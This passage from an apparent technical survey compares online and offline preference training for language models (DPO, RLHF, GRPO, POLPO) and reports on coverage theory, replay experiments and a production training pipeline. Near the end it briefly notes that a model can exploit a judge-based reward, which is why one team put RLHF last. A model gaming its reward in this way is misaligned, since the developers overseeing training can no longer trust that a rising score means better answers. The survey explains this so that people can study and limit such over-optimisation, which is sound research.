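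$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\big[h\big(p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\big]$$

RLHF without its KL penalty is one of these objectives if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In that case $h(p)=\log(p/(1-p))$, which equals the difference between the two rewards. With the penalty, the objective can also improve because the policy moves closer to the reference model.

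DPO lacks win-rate correspondence, even when it trains on fresh samples. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad answer, the judge always prefers the good one, and the reference model writes each half the time. With $\beta=1$ and both answers in each pair sampled from the policy, the average loss changes as follows:

| Probability of the good answer | Online DPO loss | Win rate over the reference model |
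|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.543 | 65% |
| 0.90 | 0.587 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 0.680 | 74.5% |

The loss falls, then rises while the policy keeps improving, because a better policy produces more pairs of identical answers, each with a loss of 0.693. The updates still push towards the good answer because they treat the sampled pairs as fixed. So online DPO can work well even though its loss is a poor measure of progress. Zhang and Ranganath recommend using win rate to choose a checkpoint.

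Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lacks both properties. If both answers in each pair come from the starting policy $\pi_0$, perfect fine-tuning on the chosen ones gives a win rate over that policy of

$$\frac12+2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\bar p(x,y)\big]$$

where $\bar p(x,y)$ is the answer's average chance of beating another answer from $\pi_0$. In the example, this chance is 75% for the good answer and 25% for the bad one, so the variance is 0.0625 and the win rate 62.5%. A policy that always wrote the good answer would reach 75%. The formula implies that a starting policy whose answers are all about equally good has little to gain.

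Repeating the process with fresh samples removes this limit. In the ideal case, the share of good answers in the example rises from 50% to 75% after one round, 94% after two and 99.6% after three.

Objectives that directly target win rate are hard to optimise in practice. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B with 72 combinations of dataset, $h$, $\beta$ and source of preference probabilities, and win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, RLHF with a learned reward model reached win rates of 55% to 70%, depending on $\beta$. When they replaced the reward model with the judge that measured the win rates, RLHF reached only 42% to 55%, so errors in the reward model can't explain the poor results.

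The drop in a run's training loss predicted its win rate better than any of the choices they varied. They conclude that RLHF is best in theory, followed by DPO and then fine-tuning on chosen answers, but that RLHF is the hardest to optimise and fine-tuning the easiest. They suggest training several times with different random seeds. All these runs used one small model and one implementation of PPO, so better tuning might have brought the results closer to the theory.

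### Replaying the data from an online run

Tang and colleagues investigated why their online policies wrote better answers than their offline ones, even though both used the IPO loss. To test whether the online policies had benefited from training on a wider variety of answers, the team saved every batch from an online run, including the labels from the smaller preference model. Training a new policy on these batches in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected, because every update was the same.

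They then shuffled the saved data and trained on it offline. The answers and labels were the same, but on three of the four datasets the results were little better than with ordinary offline training. On the fourth, from Chatbot Arena, the results came close to those of online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but more shuffling made performance considerably worse.

This is likely because a comparison helps most when the policy might write the answers in it. The last pairs of an online run contain answers that the starting policy hardly ever writes, and the first pairs correct mistakes that a later policy no longer makes.

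Tang and colleagues also built a dataset from the answers of a strong policy, one that had completed 4,000 steps of online training, and had the golden judge label the pairs. Policies trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model, though in theory they should have surpassed the policy that wrote the answers. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails here because it assumes the data can include every possible answer.

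Offline training worked best on data close to the starting policy, like the data in the first round of an online run. Pairs with one answer from the starting policy and one from an online policy at step 800 worked better than pairs from steps 800 and 4,000. The original dataset, whose answers Tang and colleagues had trained the starting policy to imitate, was also hard to beat. A larger difference in quality between the two answers did not by itself improve results.

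The importance of order also depended on the loss and the size of the model. When the policy learned only to imitate the better answer in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online training, and on Chatbot Arena so did ordinary offline data. As the policies grew to 11 billion parameters, shuffled data came closer to online training on two of three datasets, while ordinary offline data caught up more slowly.

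### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap through coverage, which describes how well the training data represent the answers that a policy might write. They assume that the answers in the data come from the reference model and look for a constant $C$ such that, for every prompt and answer,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

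Global coverage requires the inequality to hold for every possible policy $\pi$. For any answer, some policy writes it with certainty, so the reference model must give every answer a probability of at least $1/C$. The 50-token answer in the background section had a probability of about 2 in 10²², so $C$ would have to be at least 5 × 10²¹ to cover it. Local coverage requires the inequality only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so its constant is never larger and can be much smaller.

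Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. For both methods, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned rewards on the reference model's answers and $C$ is the global coverage constant for DPO and the local one for RLHF. The difference comes from the KL penalty, which RLHF computes on answers from the current policy. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy stays within $2R/\beta$ nats of the reference model. The local constant can still be large, because a policy can make individual answers far more likely without exceeding this limit.

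They show why DPO needs global coverage with an example in which a prompt has three possible answers and the reference model writes only the first two. DPO learns implicit rewards for these two that are both slightly too low. If they are 0.05 too low and $\beta=0.1$, each answer's probability is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, times what it should be. The two answers together then have a probability of 61%, and the other 39% goes to the third answer, which may be terrible. The difference between the two implicit rewards is exactly right, so the error doesn't affect the DPO loss or implicit-reward accuracy. This example needs only small errors in the rewards, whereas Xu and colleagues' earlier example with three answers allowed arbitrarily large ones.

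Song and colleagues keep the DPO loss on old pairs but add a KL penalty computed on fresh samples. These samples need no labels, so the method needs no reward model. They call the method hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), but it is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of the same name. On forum-post summaries with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. Fresh samples can therefore help even without new judgments, though HyPO's win rates on summaries were below published results for PPO.

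Coverage can also improve during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses online DPO for a simplified policy. If each batch is large enough, every update brings the policy closer to the ideal one, so the next batch contains more of the answers that matter and is more informative. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, online DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In the worst case, any method that learns only from the starting policy's answers needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000.

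Kim and colleagues also design a sampling scheme that converges in two rounds, so well-chosen data can replace many rounds of sampling. Their theory assumes that each new comparison reflects people's true preferences. But in RLHF, the new labels usually come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons.

### Why a separately trained judge helps

This is puzzling because, if developers train the reward model and the offline policy on the same comparisons, on-policy training uses no additional information about what people like. The reward model can only lose some of the information in the data, and sampling from the policy can't add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both approaches lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions and that training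 finds the exact optimum.

Their experiments on forum-post summaries nevertheless found a clear advantage for online training. They trained a reward model and an offline DPO policy from the same starting model and the same pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. Offline and online DPO used the same loss and all the same training settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of preference data. A policy already trained with offline DPO improved further after a round of online DPO, without any new human judgments.

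Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for online DPO's advantage over offline DPO. Longer training wasn't the reason, because both policies took the same number of steps. If the extra samples made optimisation easier, more of them should have helped, but nearly tripling the data with new prompts barely raised the win rate. The advantage also didn't depend on varied training answers, since online DPO still improved a policy trained with offline DPO when all the answers came from the starting policy.

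But the reward model was clearly more accurate at ordering held-out pairs than a model of the same size that scored answers by summed log-probability. Adding DPO's reference model to that score reduced its accuracy further. When the researchers used these scorers for best-of-N sampling, the win rates followed the same order once N was large.

They attribute this to a generation-verification gap, in which recognising a good answer is simpler than writing one. A reward model scores a finished answer. A policy generates each token before the rest of the answer exists, so its probabilities must reflect how all the possible continuations would turn out. The simpler task is easier to learn from limited data. On-policy training then searches only among policies that score well under a fairly simple reward model, while offline training searches among all policies.

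If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which left little to plan, and online DPO added about one point at most. In the second, they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a particular human-written summary in the same order. Judging well would require knowing that summary, which would make writing the best answer trivial. Online DPO didn't improve the results, though further offline training improved them slightly.

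*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* rejects this explanation. The two special tasks differ from ordinary summarisation in other ways, such as answer length.

The two sets of experiments are compatible, although Swamy and colleagues doubt Tang and colleagues' conclusion that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. Tang and colleagues' shuffled data kept the separate judge's labels and removed only the match between each pair and the current policy, yet most of the benefit of on-policy training disappeared on three datasets. The two-word and ROUGE-L experiments kept the fresh samples but removed the judge's advantage over the policy, and most of the benefit disappeared again. On-policy training may therefore need both a judge that has learned something the policy has not and answers that the policy is currently likely to write.

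### Comparing a group of fresh answers

Many developers now sample more than two answers at a time. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) draws a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and calculates its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{s}$$

Here $R_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size. A limit on how much probabilities can change in one update keeps training stable. Because the group's mean serves as an estimate of the expected reward on a given prompt, GRPO doesn't need a critic, the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

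For rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3.54, so the advantages are 1.70, −0.28, −0.57 and −0.85. GRPO therefore uses the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. With only two answers, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless there is a tie. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. For rewards of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even if the differences are only noise. If all the rewards are equal, the group provides no signal.

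GRPO doesn't need a smooth reward, so it avoids one of the difficulties that search-engine researchers faced. *Beyond Static Best-of-N* (2026) applies GRPO to a language model that writes whole lists of recommendations. The reward for a list can be its NDCG, without a surrogate loss that approximates sorting.

### Rankings in on-policy training

Several methods from 2026 combine fresh samples with the ranking ideas from the previous section. *GOPO* (2026) replaces GRPO's advantages with equally spaced values, from 2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. The table compares the two methods on two groups of four answers.

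| Rewards | GRPO advantages | GOPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 2, 1 | 1.70, −0.28, −0.57, −0.85 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |
| 10, 9.9, 9.8, 1 | 0.60, 0.58, 0.55, −1.73 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |

GOPO is a sensible choice if only the order of the reward model's scores is reliable. But in the second group, it makes a nearly perfect answer less likely because that answer ranked third.

Using only the order of the scores can also favour risky behaviour. Suppose one way of answering always scores 5, while another scores 6 in 60% of attempts and 0 in the rest. The second wins 60% of comparisons, although its average is 3.6. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis that describes GRPO as risk-neutral and DPO as risk-seeking to a limited degree. The paper's own ranking method shares DPO's tendency.

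That method doesn't need several attempts at the same task. It stores recent attempts, repeatedly draws small random sets from the store, and trains the policy to imitate the best ones in each set. If it keeps the better of two, the best attempt in the store gets twice the average weight, the median one gets the average weight, and the worst gets none. In tests on a puzzle game and on answering questions with a search engine, it performed as well as GRPO and PPO. The stored attempts come from slightly older policies, so training apparently still works when samples are a little out of date, as Tang and colleagues also found with mild shuffling.

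*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tests the ranking loss itself more directly. Its method, POLPO, is for tasks with several automatic checks, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. It ranks one answer above another only if the first passes every check that the second passes and at least one more. Suppose program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 3, and program C passes only test 1. Then A ranks above C, and B is not ranked against either. POLPO adds up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of the three full rankings in which A comes before C, and trains the policy to increase this sum.

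All the methods in the next table trained the model on eight fresh answers per prompt and used the same checks. The figures show how often the final model's answers passed every check. The first three columns are programming tests, and the last two test how well models follow instructions.

| Method | MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3-4B | APPS | IFM5 | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 62.4% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 57.3% |
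| GRPO, share of checks passed | 42.5% | 66.6% | 23.3% | 57.1% | 89.1% |
| DPO, all ranked pairs | 39.7% | 66.3% | 21.7% | 61.0% | 89.0% |
| GraphDPO | 41.3% | 65.9% | 21.8% | 59.6% | 89.7% |
| POLPO | 44.7% | 67.9% | 25.9% | 61.3% | 90.1% |

DPO and POLPO used the same rule for ranking answers, so comparing them isolates the effect of the listwise loss. POLPO's advantage over DPO ranges from 0.3 points on IFM5 to 5 points on MBPP with the smaller model. The results are averages of three runs, except on APPS, where each method was run only once. GraphDPO, the listwise method from the previous section that skips ties, did no better than pairwise DPO on two of the five tests.

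Yamashita and colleagues also compared training methods while keeping the order of the answers the same. When they ranked answers by the share of checks passed, the listwise loss reached 42.0% on MBPP with the smaller model and 67.4% with the larger one. GRPO with the same information reached 42.5% and 66.6%, differences within the variation between runs. Using POLPO's ranking rule in GRPO's update also brought no gain over ordinary GRPO, so only the combination of the rule and the listwise loss clearly helped.

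A small experiment shows the advantage of POLPO's ranking rule most clearly. A program must give the right output for 60 numbers. The output is one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11, and both words combined for multiples of both. At one point in training, GRPO's programs handled 98% of the numbers correctly on average, but had only a 0.03% chance of giving the right output for 33, which is a multiple of both. Fixing this one output could add little to the score because nearly all the others were already right.

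These experiments suggest that more of the gain comes from fresh sampling than from the listwise loss. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, fresh sampling added 10 to 12 points when the loss stayed the same. When both methods used fresh sampling, listwise losses added at most about five points over pairwise DPO in the table, and often less than two. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, moving from two fresh answers to four with the ordinary loss made the text slightly worse. But the tasks and models differ, and none of these experiments varied both the loss and the sampling at once.

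### Costs and limits

Generating fresh answers takes a lot of computation. Swamy and colleagues needed 25 samples per prompt for each pair they trained on. By contrast, in Yamashita and colleagues' programming experiments, replacing GRPO's loss with their more complicated one added less than 0.1% to the training time. Generating fresh attempts can be even harder for agents that act in live systems. De Vries and colleagues point out that GRPO requires all the attempts in a group to start from the same state, which may be impractical to recreate, for example after a security incident.

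The judge also becomes less reliable as training goes on. Tang and colleagues measured the smaller preference model's accuracy on pairs from an online run. It stayed well above the policies' accuracy, but fell as the policy moved away from the preference model's training data. This is one cause of the over-optimisation described earlier, and more sampling can't fix it. Developers can limit the damage by collecting new human judgments during training or by stopping early.

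On-policy training also can't learn from answers that the policy never writes. If a correct solution has a probability of one in a million, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight answers will contain it. If no answer in a group succeeds and the reward counts only complete success, GRPO learns nothing from that group. POLPO can still learn from partial successes, but only if one answer in the group clearly improves on another. Examples written by people or stronger models can teach such solutions directly.

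Sometimes offline training is enough, as in the *CroCo* experiments described earlier and in Tang and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena data with a policy that only imitated the better answers. Tang and colleagues also cite work by Tajwar and others on when online training brings no clear gain, for example when the offline data already includes the answers with the highest rewards.

### Current practice

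Developers now often combine training on outside examples with training on the model's own answers. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that outside examples can teach a model behaviour it would not reliably produce by itself. Training on the model's own answers then improves what it actually does. Offline preference training mostly changes which of its existing behaviours a model is likely to choose.

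Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such process in detail. The team started from an open base model with 106 billion parameters and trained it to imitate about nine million examples from public datasets, many of them written by other models. Seven stages of reinforcement learning followed, covering reasoning, programming, following instructions, three kinds of work with tools, and finally RLHF. In these stages, the team left out prompts that the model already solved every time, and usually those it never solved. In a group method, every answer to such a prompt would get the same reward.

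The team ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model could exploit the reward. Mathematics and programming came early because automatic checks can verify the answers. RLHF came last because its reward, a judge's opinion of open-ended answers, is the easiest to exploit, and a short final stage gives the model less time to exploit it. Chang and colleagues say that some of their conclusions come from training experience, not controlled experiments.

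They evaluated the RLHF stage by win rate on the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark. The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The official version of the same base model, further trained by its own developers, scored 55.0% and 60.3%. Every stage changes the same parameters, so later training can undo earlier gains. The model solved 67.8% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench Verified test after the programming-agent stage, but 65.6% at the end of training.
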